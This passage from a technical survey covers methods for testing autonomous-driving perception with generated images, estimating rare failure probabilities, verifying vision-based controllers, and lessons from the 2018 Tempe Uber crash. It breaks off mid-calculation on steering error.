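*Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) replaces an object in a driving scene with a generated version of the same object, based on a view of it from another moment. Since the scene should still contain the same object in the same place, any change in an object detector's output comes from the editing. The detector BEVFusion found the regenerated objects almost as well as the originals, and its boxes for the other objects hardly moved.

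*ReactBench-AD* (2026) describes a similar check on a larger scale. Driving models had failed to brake for pedestrians and cars inserted into their path, possibly just because the insertions looked wrong. An ordinary detector found 99.3% of about 51,000 inserted objects, counting only detection boxes that were absent from the original image. Most of the objects it missed were partly outside the picture or poorly lit. Some of the driving models also failed to brake for real stationary vehicles, which is better evidence that the models are at fault.

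Generated objects can also be too easy to detect. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested detectors that look for whatever a text prompt names. One detector, Grounding DINO, seemed to find the generated objects relatively easily, so the researchers inserted plain white and grey ovals to test whether a sharp edge was enough to trigger a detection. If an inserted pedestrian has a crisper outline than a real one at dusk, a detector may find the inserted pedestrian but miss the real one. A good score on inserted objects is therefore weak evidence of safety.

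### Repainting simulator frames

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, combined a simulator with image generation. The simulator calculates how the car moves and draws each camera frame as usual. A generator then repaints the frame, for instance as a desert or a dust storm, and the driving network sees only the repainted version. Its commands go back to the simulator, so the test runs in a closed loop and can end in a crash. They compared three editing strategies:

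- Instruction-editing gives a diffusion model the frame and a command such as "change season to autumn". The model may alter any part of the frame, including the road.
- Inpainting keeps the road pixels, whose location the simulator knows exactly, and repaints everything else from a text prompt.
- Inpainting with refinement adds noise to the inpainted frame and removes it again, guided by the edges in the original. This blends the old road into its new surroundings but may change its shape slightly.

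An automatic validator then checks whether the road has kept its shape. A segmentation network marks the road pixels in the original and repainted frames, and the validator scores how well the two shapes match, from 0 to 1. It rejects the repainted frame if the score is below 0.9. It rejected about 48% of the frames from instruction-editing, 12% from inpainting with refinement and under 1% from inpainting.

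People compared 108 pairs of frames, half of which the validator had accepted, and at least two thirds of them agreed on 87.

| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
|---|---|---|
| Validator accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Validator rejected | 16 | 20 |

Baresi and colleagues report a false-positive rate as low as 3%, or 3 of all 87 pairs. The validator accepted 3 of the 23 pairs with a changed road, and this 13% rate is more useful to a tester. The validator also rejected a quarter of the good pairs, which only slows testing.

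Diffusion models are too slow to run inside a simulator (0.9 to 2.2 seconds per frame in this study), and consecutive frames may not match. Baresi and colleagues therefore used the diffusion images to train a small network for each condition and strategy. Each network repainted a frame in about 12 milliseconds and lengthened tests by only 2%.

#### The driving failures

Baresi and colleagues tested four lane-keeping networks in Udacity's simulator, running each network under nine conditions with each of the three strategies, for a total of 108 simulated drives. The cars left the lane or hit something 600 times. The simulator's own weather and lighting had produced 31 failures. They report a twentyfold increase, but this compares raw counts without adjusting for the number of drives.

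Instruction-editing caused 411 of the 600 failures, compared with 97 for inpainting and 92 for inpainting with refinement. People had rated the instruction-edited images the least realistic of the three, and Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that this lack of realism may have caused errors in the driving networks. The 92 failures from inpainting with refinement, which was rated most realistic, are therefore better evidence than the total. Even this evidence is limited, because people rated the diffusion models' images, while the cars drove on frames from the small networks.

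One result suggests that the editing did not cause all of the failures. After further training on a mixture of original and repainted images, the driving networks made 35.2% fewer errors on average in the simulator's own conditions, where no generator had altered the images.

Baresi and colleagues also tried the method in CARLA with InterFuser, a driving system that uses three cameras and lidar. It committed no infractions on the original frames, but on the repainted ones it ran 25 red lights and hit 3 vehicles. The validator now checked vehicles, pedestrians, signs and traffic lights as well as the road, but it compared only their shapes. A red light that the generator had repainted green or grey could therefore pass the check, so someone would need to inspect the frames before attributing all 25 violations to InterFuser. The lidar data stayed the same, whereas real dust would affect both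 the cameras and the lidar.

### Control, realism, labels and cost

| | Scene program | Altered photographs | Repainted simulator frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Position, angle, model, time and weather, within the engine's limits | Objects and poses found in other photographs, or the weather of the whole image | Layout from the simulator, surroundings from a prompt |
| Realism | Game graphics | Real camera images with possible faults in size, light and shadow | Depends strongly on the editing strategy |
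| Certainty of labels | Exact, unless the engine adds objects or hides them | Good for inserted objects, assumed for weather changes | Exact before repainting, then dependent on the validator |
| Cost | A short program and a few seconds per scene, plus any new 3D models | 0.1 to 0.6 seconds per image for Woodlief and colleagues, given labelled photographs | More than four hours of GPU time to train each small network, then milliseconds per frame |

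A scene program is the best place to start when testing the detector on the pedestrian at dusk, because it can vary her distance, her coat and the parked van separately. A rule can then describe the combinations that the detector gets wrong. Pasting her into street photographs shows whether the same combinations cause errors with real backgrounds. But a pedestrian cut out of a daylight photograph would fail the brightness check in a dusk scene, so the tester needs source photographs taken at dusk or a generator that can adjust the light.

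Repainted frames are suited instead to testing whether a car that drives well in the simulator's few conditions can also cope with others. Their labels are correct only if the right action stays the same after repainting. Baresi and colleagues left out snow because a car on a slippery road may need to steer differently even if the road has the same shape. Zhang and colleagues, however, made snow one of their two test conditions and expected the steering to stay roughly the same.

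## How likely a found failure is

If a search finds a street scene at dusk in which the detector misses a pedestrian, and people confirm that she is there, the developer knows that a failure exists. The developer still doesn't know whether the generator would produce such a scene once in a hundred random draws or once in a billion, because the search favored latent vectors on which the detector did badly and stopped at the first failure.

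A developer may also want to know which failure is the most likely, so as to fix it first. If the numbers in a latent vector z follow the standard normal distribution, then

density(z) is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂² + …) / 2)

and the most likely failure is the failing vector closest to the centre of the latent space. Byun and colleagues rewarded something similar in their search, but their plausibility score adds up exp(−z_i²) over the numbers in the vector. Moving one of 32 numbers from 0 to 6 costs at most one point out of 32, although it makes the vector about 66 million times less likely. Their search could therefore favour vectors that the generator would practically never draw.

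The most likely failure can also be a poor guide to the total risk, since many less likely failures may together happen far more often.

### The failure probability

How often failures occur is a separate question, and the answer is the failure probability:

p = probability that C(G(z)) ≠ y, with z drawn from the generator's own distribution

The failure rate is the share of random latent vectors that lead to a failure. Byun and colleagues used random sampling to estimate it at about 0.33% for their digit classifier, or 0.22% if only valid images count. The error rate among the images from their search is much higher, but it measures how well the search finds failures, not how often the classifier fails.

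Random sampling becomes expensive when failures are rare. Suppose that a system fails exactly when one number in the latent vector exceeds 4. A standard normal number does so with a probability of about 3.2 in 100,000. With N random draws, the relative error of the estimate is roughly

1 / √(N × p)

For an error of 10%, N × p has to be 100, so the tester needs about 100 failures, which requires about 3.2 million draws. With a diffusion model that takes two seconds per picture, this would take more than ten weeks.

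### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws more often from the region where failures occur and then corrects for having done so. In the example, the tester draws the critical number from a normal distribution centred on 4 instead of 0. About half the draws now fail. Each failing draw counts with a weight, its density under the original distribution divided by its density under the new one:

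weight = exp(−z²/2) ÷ exp(−(z − 4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4z)

A draw of 4.2 gets a weight of 0.00015 and a draw of 5 gets 0.000006. Draws below 4 are not failures and count as zero. The average over all draws is again about 3.2 in 100,000, but a relative error of 10% takes only about 450 draws, roughly 7,000 times fewer than before.

Saving draws this way depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the system also fails when the number is below −4, which doubles the true probability. Draws centred on 4 will almost never land there, so the tester's estimate will be about half the true probability, and the tester can't tell from the 450 draws that it is wrong. Drawing half the vectors around −4 would fix this, but the tester would already have to suspect that the system fails there.

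### Diffusion models that sample failures

The cross-entropy method is one way to learn where the failures are. It repeatedly fits a normal distribution to the draws that come closest to failing. A single normal distribution suits failures that lie close together but not ones scattered over several regions. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model instead in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*.

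They simulated a car crossing an intersection while another vehicle approaches from the south, north, west or east. The car measures the other vehicle's relative position and velocity 23 times through a noisy sensor. The diffusion model generates the errors in those measurements, 92 numbers in all, and no images. Training goes like this:

1. Draw 256 error sequences from ordinary sensor noise, simulate each one and record the smallest distance between the vehicles.
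2. Train the diffusion model on these sequences and their distances.
3. Ask the model for sequences that lead to smaller distances, simulate them and add them to the collection.
4. Set a new cut-off at the closest tenth of the new simulations, train on everything in the collection below it, and return to step 3 until the cut-off reaches zero or stops falling.

To check the result, Wang and colleagues also ran hundreds of millions of simulations with ordinary noise. The last column gives a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the variety among the collisions in those simulations the diffusion samples reproduced.

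| Other vehicle comes from | Collisions with ordinary noise | Collisions among diffusion samples | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 per million | 21.3% | 0.80 |
| North | 757 per million | 0.48% | 0.90 |
| West | 21.7 per million | 0.94% | 0.43 |
| East | 92.5 per million | 1.60% | 0.78 |

For the south, 707 million ordinary simulations produced 1,028 collisions, and the cross-entropy method found none. The diffusion model raised the collision rate by a factor of almost 150,000. For the north, after 90 hours of training, it raised the rate only about sixfold, less than the cross-entropy method did.

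The 21.3% isn't a failure probability. To estimate one from the diffusion samples, a tester would have to weight each sequence as in importance sampling, which requires knowing how likely the diffusion model was to generate it. Training also doesn't weight sequences by how likely ordinary noise is to produce them, so the evidence that the generated failures are realistic comes from comparing them with ordinary simulations. Those simulations took three weeks on a computer cluster, and a tester who can run them needs the diffusion model less.

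Wang and colleagues chose the noise level to get a reasonable number of collisions, so the ordinary rates don't describe a real car. By their published figures, the standard deviation of the position error is more than 60 times the width of a lane.

### From the generator to the road

A perception system can fail at a very different rate on generated inputs than it does in use. Byun and colleagues' digit classifier misread 0.85% of real test digits but 0.33% of generated ones. A likely reason is that the generator produces mostly typical digits. For pictures of clothes, the two rates were closer in proportion, at 7.3% on real pictures and 8.2% on generated ones.

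A generator also inherits the frequencies in its training data, so pedestrians at dusk may be rare or missing in its output. These frequencies can be arbitrary. In *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022) chose to degrade half of a set of handwritten digits with both blur and noise, then trained a GAN on the full set. Their generator therefore produces degraded digits about half the time.

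In the same study, accuracy fell as images moved away from the centre of the correctly classified ones in latent space, and it fell faster for a classifier trained on clean digits than for one trained on degraded digits. Results of this kind are easier to apply to other settings than an overall failure rate, because they give the failure rate under a given condition without assuming how common that condition is.

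A tester who knows how common each condition is on the road can then combine the two:

failure rate on the road = sum over conditions of (share of the condition on the road × failure rate in that condition)

Suppose a detector fails in 20% of dusk scenes with dark clothing and in 0.1% of all other scenes. If such dusk scenes make up 0.1% of the generator's output, the detector fails in about 0.12% of generated scenes. If they make up 2% of the scenes the fleet encounters, the failure rate on the road is about 0.5%, four times as high. Correcting the generator-based estimate requires road data, and the correction can't account for scenes the generator never produces.

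### Covering the latent space

Some testers aim to cover the latent space evenly, so that no region goes untested just because it is unlikely. Input Distribution Coverage, a later proposal by Dola and colleagues, measures this coverage with a VAE. It encodes the test images, divides the range of each latent number into intervals, and counts the combinations of intervals that the tests have reached. Counting every full combination would be infeasible, since 32 numbers with five intervals each have about 2 × 10²² of them. Pairs of numbers have only 12,400 combinations and triples have 620,000, so the method uses combinatorial testing, as the search for minivan errors did.

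This measure describes the inputs, whereas neuron coverage describes the network's internal activity. A tester can use it to discover that a thousand test images all show similar slants and stroke widths. But a combination counts as covered after a single test, whether or not the classifier got that test right.

A test set can cover every interval and still be very unlikely to contain a failure. In the earlier example, a system fails when one number exceeds 4. If the five intervals are equally likely, the top one begins at 0.84, and only about one in 6,300 random draws from it is above 4. Coverage also counts common and rare combinations equally, and it doesn't account for images the VAE can't represent.

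### Proofs made through a generator

Even when sampling finds no failures, it can't prove that there are none. Verification tools sometimes can. Given a range for each input of a neural network, they calculate bounds on its output. This is practical for a few inputs, but a camera image has thousands of pixels, and *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established mathematical description of the images a system might receive.

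Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used a generator as that description. They studied a Cessna taxiing down a runway at 5 metres per second in a flight simulator, steered by a network that takes 8 × 16 greyscale images from a wing camera as input.

1. They trained a conditional GAN on 10,000 images. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two latent numbers for other variation, such as whether a centre-line dash is visible. They then trained a smaller network to imitate the GAN, because the tools could not handle the original.

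2. They joined the generator to the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, and its output determines the steering angle.

3. They divided the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm by half a degree. For each cell, the tool calculated the smallest and largest steering angle over every state in the cell and every allowed latent vector.

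4. From these limits they worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. The calculation errs on the side of including too many.

5. They marked every cell off the runway as unsafe, and then every cell from which the aircraft might reach an unsafe one. From the remaining cells, the aircraft can't leave the runway.

The proof covers any starting position on the runway, provided the heading error is reasonably small. The result is inconclusive for the marked cells on the runway, where the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards. A second proof shows that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10° reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

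Both guarantees assume that the generator can produce every image the camera might record. Katz and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and offer a recall measure to test it. For each training image, the tool finds the closest image the generator can produce. Recall is the share of training images with a match within a chosen distance. The measure exposed one generator that, because of mode collapse, drew only the gaps between the centre-line dashes. A proof based on that generator would not have covered the dashes.

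Recall is weaker evidence than the proof it supports, because it counts close matches as well as exact ones, and adversarial examples show that a small difference in pixels can change a network's output. The training images also come from one 200-metre stretch of one runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. They narrowed the proof further by limiting both latent numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8, because the generator produced faulty images near the edges. This removed 36% of the latent square but hardly changed recall.

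#### A generator without a latent vector

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, object that a GAN's latent numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody knows what limits to set for them. Wide limits also make the calculated ranges grow until they are useless. Their generator has no latent vector and produces exactly one image for each physical state. World models usually predict future sensor data from past data and actions, but this one only generates the current view.

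Its training loss penalises differences in the pixels and also in the controller's response:

loss = weighted pixel error + λ × (action on the generated image − action on the real image)²

Geng and colleagues tested the method on three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car up a hill and swinging up a pendulum. They divided the starting states into cells and measured what percentage of the cells that really succeed the method could confirm. It confirmed 85% for the cart and 93% for the pendulum, compared with 76% for each with a GAN. The hill comparison is unusable because the GAN's scores contradict the paper's explanation of them.

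These figures apply to the system with generated images. To extend them to the real system, Geng and colleagues ran both systems from the same random starting points and recorded the largest gap between each pair of trajectories. They then used conformal prediction, a statistical method, to set a limit on the gap for a new pair. With 99 pairs, for example, the new gap has at least a 95% probability of being no larger than the 95th smallest. Enlarging the calculated ranges by this limit reduced the share of confirmed cells from 96% to 94% for the hill, from 93% to 65% for the pendulum, and from 85% to 13% for the cart, where small errors grow quickly.

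Even this guarantee allows one start in twenty to break the limit, and those starts may cluster where the controller is weakest. A limit that holds for all but one start in a million would need at least 999,999 pairs, so rare failures again require the large number of samples that plain sampling needs. The "real" images came from the benchmarks' own graphics software. A later version of the paper limits its guarantees to the generated system and leaves the transfer to future work.

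#### Latent numbers with a physical meaning

Removing the latent vector also removes all variation between images of the same state, such as changes in light. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) therefore restores this variation with a generator in which each latent number is a physical quantity with a stated range. A proof then covers, for example, every level of lighting between two limits.

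One procedure combnes proofs with random sampling, which found most of the failing trajectories. It was tested on a car that must brake for an obstacle. An earlier verifier, using a GAN, had left 38% of the starting states undecided. With the same GAN, the new procedure decided all of them, and on a colour version with a new generator it decided over 80%. A cell of starting states also counts as decided if the procedure found a failure in it.

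Their generator lets the latent numbers change independently at every step, so the light can jump from one extreme to the other between frames. Including such cases makes a proof of safety stronger, but a cell can also count as unsafe because of flickering that hardly ever happens on a road.

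## What a test of one frame or one software version misses

Even a correct failure probability per image does not give the risk on the road. A car acts on a sequence of images, so the risk also depends on whether errors are scattered or consecutive. The probability also applies only to the software version, roads and sensors at the time of the test, and all of these change.

### Scattered misses and lasting ones

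Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian at dusk in 10% of frames. If each miss is independent of the last, the chance that it misses her in five given frames in a row is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. But her coat, the hedge and the light hardly change in a tenth of a second, so a frame that follows a miss is likely to be missed too. If that happens with probability 0.9, the chance is

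0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.066

or about 6.6%, more than 6,500 times as high. The second detector can still have an overall miss rate of 10%, provided that it loses her in only about 1.1% of the frames that follow a correct detection. A test on shuffled frames would give both detectors the same score.

Over four seconds at ten frames a second, the first detector has about a one in 3,000 chance of losing her for five or more frames in a row, and the second has about a 27% chance. The second detector's gaps last ten frames on average, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 14 metres. Lasting errors also make the test less informative, because 1,000 consecutive frames measure the second detector's miss rate only about as precisely as 59 independent frames would.

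A short miss, however, can be harmless. Suppose the tracker has followed the pedestrian for a second at a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, and the detector then misses her in one frame. The tracker moves its estimate of her position 14 cm further along her course and gives the planner a position almost as good as a measured one. Even if she stopped at that moment, the estimate would be only 14 cm off. A latent-space search that found this frame would have found a real detector failure, on a valid image with the right label, but the car would still brake as it would have without the miss.

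A tracker helps less when a pedestrian first steps out from behind a van, because it has no track to continue. It can also make the result worse if the detector detects her but mislabels her.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash. The system would have passed a test that checked only whether it had detected an object.

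The system predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever the class changed, it made a new prediction without using the earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
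| 5.2 | Unknown | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown by turns | Standing still and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

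The system could tell that the woman was walking across the road only from her successive positions, and it discarded those positions whenever it changed her classification. If it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, it could have predicted that she would cross away from a crosswalk, but it never classified her as one.

Without the lost time, the car could have stopped before the collision. By the recorded speeds, it was about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly the system could brake. The system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, at about 22 metres, when braking within those limits could no longer prevent the collision. It then held off braking for one second. Uber had designed this wait because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Such a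 wait filters out brief false detections, but it also delays braking in a real emergency. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road and the system as the probable cause, not the changing classifications. She was not watching because her phone, which was streaming a television show, had distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against their complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

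Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it was driving the car. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The perception errors were dangerous partly because there was no working backup, which no test of the perception system could have shown.

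### Searching for damaging sequences

Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, searched for sequences of disturbances instead of single bad frames. Their system under test combined a lidar detector, a tracker and a network that predicts where other vehicles will go. The search works like this:

1. The tool replays a 20-second recording of a real drive in clear weather.

2. At each step, a physics-based rain model removes some lidar points, shifts others and adds reflections from raindrops. It also calculates how likely that disturbance is.

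3. The perception system updates its tracks and predictions from the altered data.

4. The run counts as a failure if the system loses a vehicle or places it more than 2 metres from its true position. It also counts if even the best of the five most confident predictions ends more than 15 metres from where the vehicle really went.

5. A failing sequence scores the sum of log p(disturbance) over its steps, and a run without a failure receives a large penalty.

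Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failure with the best score is the most likely one found. Delecki and colleagues chose the disturbances using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences and returns more often to beginnings that have scored well.

They first demonstrated the method on one turning vehicle, using a simpler disturbance that removed each of the vehicle's lidar points with 10% probability. Removing a point instead of keeping it makes a sequence one-ninth as likely, so the search favours sequences that remove few points. The search found a failure that removed 15 points from the front of the vehicle in a single step. The detector's estimate of the vehicle's heading turned by almost 180°, and the predicted path ran opposite to the true one. An attack that treats each frame separately removed 112 points, spread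 over every step, and only made the detector miss the vehicle.

A tracker can compensate for one missing frame, but here one incorrect frame was enough to make the prediction wrong. How serious an error is therefore depends on more than how long it lasts.

Delecki and colleagues then tried the rain model on 123 recordings. The table gives the percentage in which each search found a failure.

| Rain and type of failure | Tree search | Random search |
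|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 mm per hour, tracking or prediction | 51.2% | 25.1% |
| 5 to 15 mm per hour, tracking or prediction | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| 5 to 15 mm per hour, prediction only | 29.3% | 21.9% |

The frame-by-frame attack caused failures in 69.1% of recordings, but none were prediction failures, because the system predicts no path for a vehicle it has lost track of. In one failure from the tree search, rain made the system predict that a car alongside would turn into its lane, when the car was driving straight. A real vehicle might brake needlessly in response, but a replayed recording cannot show the effects of braking.

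Both searches had the same number of attempts, but the tree search took 90 minutes per recording and the random search took 60, so some of the difference in their results might disappear with equal computing time. Each search tried up to 2,000 sequences per recording, so the percentages don't measure how likely rain is to cause a failure.

"Likely" here means likely according to the rain model, assuming each step's disturbance is independent of the last. But dirt on a sensor or spray from a lorry can last for many frames. The search would give such a disturbance too low a probability because it would multiply the probabilities of the separate steps, as in the calculation above that put the five-frame miss at one in 100,000.

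### Weighing errors by their effect on the plan

Ordinary detection scores count a missed pedestrian ahead and a missed parked car behind as one miss each. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed to weigh errors by how much they change the planned drive. They train a planner that gives a probability for each place the car might be at each future moment. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, and compare the results:

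score = sum over future moments of KL(plan from true objects ‖ plan from detected objects)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if the plan stays the same.

For a simplified example, reduce the plan to two options. With the true objects, the planner gives stopping a probability of 0.9 and driving on 0.1. If the detector misses the pedestrian, these become 0.2 and 0.8, and the divergence is

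0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.8) ≈ 1.15

If it misses the parked car behind instead, the probabilities might shift to 0.88 and 0.12, with a divergence of about 0.002. The first miss now counts several hundred times as much as the second.

However, the score depends on the planner. A planner that has learned to ignore pedestrians at the kerb will give the same plan whether or not the detector finds them, so missing them won't affect the detector's score. A developer who uses a different planner in the car may need to score the detector again.

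Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *EMPERROR*, went a step further and searched for the detector errors that most endanger a given plan. Their generator produces no images. It is a conditional VAE that learns from a detector's past output to turn a list of true objects and a road map into boxes with similar errors. It can miss an object, misplace it, draw it twice or invent one, and the errors of neighbouring objects can be related. A search then changes the latent vectors to raise

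score = −(smallest distance between the planned path and any object) + λ × log-likelihood of the latent vectors

Each latent value is also clamped to within a set number of standard deviations of its mean. The second term penalizes unlikely combinations of extreme values, which clamping alone would allow.

The planner under test had learned to imitate human drivers. A search for the worst plausible errors, modelled on those of three camera-based detectors, raised the planner's collision rate by up to 85%. This is a relative increase, so a rise from 2% to 3.7% would count. The planner also uses only the boxes from a single frame, so the test shows what an error can cause but doesn't account for how long the error lasts.

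### The same error rate in a simulated car

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) varied how long perception errors lasted while a car was driving in a simulator. The car has to cross a road without traffic lights, on which five vehicles with right of way approach at up to 54 km/h. Its control software receives the vehicles' positions, predicts the gaps between them and adjusts the car's speed to reach a suitable gap. The researchers altered the positions before the control software received them, and called the resulting errors hallucinations. They could remove a vehicle, add a false one, hide part of the view, shift or rotate the positions, or delay the information.

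The experiments included 8,695 crossings without added errors and 9,661 with them, where the probability of an error ranged from 1% to 50%. For intermittent errors, the software drew at random whether to add an error in each control cycle, about every 14.5 milliseconds. For permanent errors, it drew once at the start, so the error either lasted the whole run or never occurred. At the same probability, both types produce errors in the same share of cycles on average.

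Intermittent errors raised the odds of a collision to 2.34 times those of the unaltered runs, and permanent errors raised them to 3.86 times. At the same error rate, the odds were therefore about 65% higher with permanent errors than with intermittent ones. This difference is much smaller than in the five-frame example, perhaps because the simulated car handled even brief errors poorly. Nascimento and colleagues leave the effect of temporal filtering, such as a tracker provides, to future work.

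The comparison with the unaltered runs is doubtful, though. The average closest distance to another vehicle was 8.62 metres in those runs and 1.73 metres less in the permanent condition. By design, only about 18% of the permanent runs contained an error. If the other 82% resembled the unaltered runs, the closest distance in the affected runs would have had to fall by about 9.5 metres on average, which is impossible from a starting average of 8.62. Something besides the injected errors must have differed between the two sets of runs. This doesn't affect the comparison between permanent and intermittent errors, because both were tested with the injection software switched on.

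Missing vehicles raised the odds of a collision 5.20 times, compared with 2.23 times for false vehicles. That ranking comes from one crossing and one simple controller. False vehicles could matter more on a motorway, where sudden braking is dangerous.

### What an update can break

A new software version can be better on average and still fail where the old one succeeded. Suppose a classifier labels 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, and its successor labels 9,200 correctly. These accuracy figures would be the same whether the update corrected 200 errors and added none, or corrected 1,000 and added 800.

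Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call each new error of this kind a negative flip:

negative flip rate = images that the old model read correctly and the new one misreads ÷ all images

In the example, the rate can be anything from 0 to 8%. Flips occur even when the training data stays the same, because training starts from random values and usually takes the examples in random order. Two networks with equal accuracy therefore make some of their errors on different images. If many of the flips involve pedestrians at dusk, a fleet that used to stop for them may no longer do so after an update that improved the network's overall score.

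To reduce flips, Yan and colleagues add a term to the training loss that penalises the new model for departing from the old model's output. The penalty has more weight on images that the old model classified correctly, so that training preserves correct outputs more than it copies old mistakes. Flips can still occur, especially on scenes unlike those in the training data.

An update might also make the car less safe by slowing the network, even if it makes the network more accurate. In the simulated crossing, delaying the information by 0.29 seconds had no clear effect on collisions, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of one.

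Rerunning old test images is an easy way to find those whose results change between versions, but images from a latent-space search are of limited use for this. Most of the digits that fooled one classifier in Song, Kushman and colleagues' study did not fool others. A new version could likewise handle most of its predecessor's failures correctly and fail on just as many other images. The tester therefore has to rerun the old images and repeat the search on each new version.

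Uber's repairs after the Tempe crash illustrate both needs. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and no longer waited a second before emergency braking. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the September 2018 version recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact, which is evidence that the known failure was repaired.

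Removing the wait could have brought back the false alarms it was meant to prevent, and the crash scenario can't test for those. Uber reported no increase, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h, compared with 72 km/h before the crash. The report gives little information about false alarms at the old speed.

### Changing roads and sensors

A system can also become less reliable while its software stays the same. At the time of the crash, the median in Tempe had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks and added signs telling people not to cross. A test built from the original recordings would therefore show the road as it was before these changes, when the chance of meeting a pedestrian was different.

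Sensors also change through wear, knocks and replacement. To simulate a camera that had turned on its mount, Nascimento and colleagues rotated the perceived positions of the other vehicles. A turn of 5° in either direction had no clear effect on collisions, nor did a turn of 25° to the left. A turn of 25° to the right made the odds of a collision about seven times those in the unaltered runs. They attribute this difference to the layout of the crossing, where all the traffic came from one side. Another junction might reverse the pattern, so the left-hand result does not show that a camera 25° out of line is safe.

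Replacing a sensor can improve or worsen a network's performance, as Stammel and colleagues found when they tested X-ray classifiers on images from another make of scanner. Testers therefore need to repeat their tests when the hardware changes, even if the network has not.

### What monitoring in service can add

Vehicles in service encounter the real mix of conditions, including ones that testers never thought of. Their records can provide new test cases and the frequencies of different conditions, which are needed to estimate risk.

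Counting crashes is a slow way to learn how often a system fails. Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times by the night of the crash. If 50,000 independent trips pass without a certain kind of failure, its probability could still be as high as 6 in 100,000 per trip, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a fleet making 10,000 trips a day could see such a failure every other day. The calculation also assumes the software stays the same, so trips with an earlier version are weaker evidence.

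Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its vehicles in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the test car, so those records were little help in judging how the system handled pedestrians. Yet operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Recordings of those encounters might have shown the system reclassifying the people it tracked and losing their predicted paths, even when nobody was hurt. A monitor set up to detect such changes can count them on every trip.

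Monitoring for faulty parts would not have caught this problem. Uber had recalibrated the car's sensors five days before the crash, and the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The system discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions by design.

A monitor also can't easily record what the perception system never detects. If the system detects a pedestrian at 20 metres, a developer can trace her back through the recording and count the frames in which it missed her at 40 metres. But if the system never detects her and no incident follows, the log has no record of her, and only another sensor or a person watching the video can reveal the error.

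## Open-loop tests compared with closed-loop driving

In a closed-loop test, the car's steering affects what its sensors record next, but the test takes far longer than an open-loop test, which replays a recorded drive. Several groups have therefore measured how well open-loop results predict closed-loop results.

### Two errors of the same size

Take a car with 2.7 metres between its axles, driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) on a straight road. Its steering network turns the front wheels 1° too far, always in the same direction. The sideways acceleration is then

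speed² × tan(error) ÷ wheelbase = 15² × 0.0175 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 1.45 m/s²

and after t seconds the car is about ½ × 1.45 × t² metres off course. If nothing corrects the error, the car has moved 1.5 metres sideways in about 1.4 seconds.

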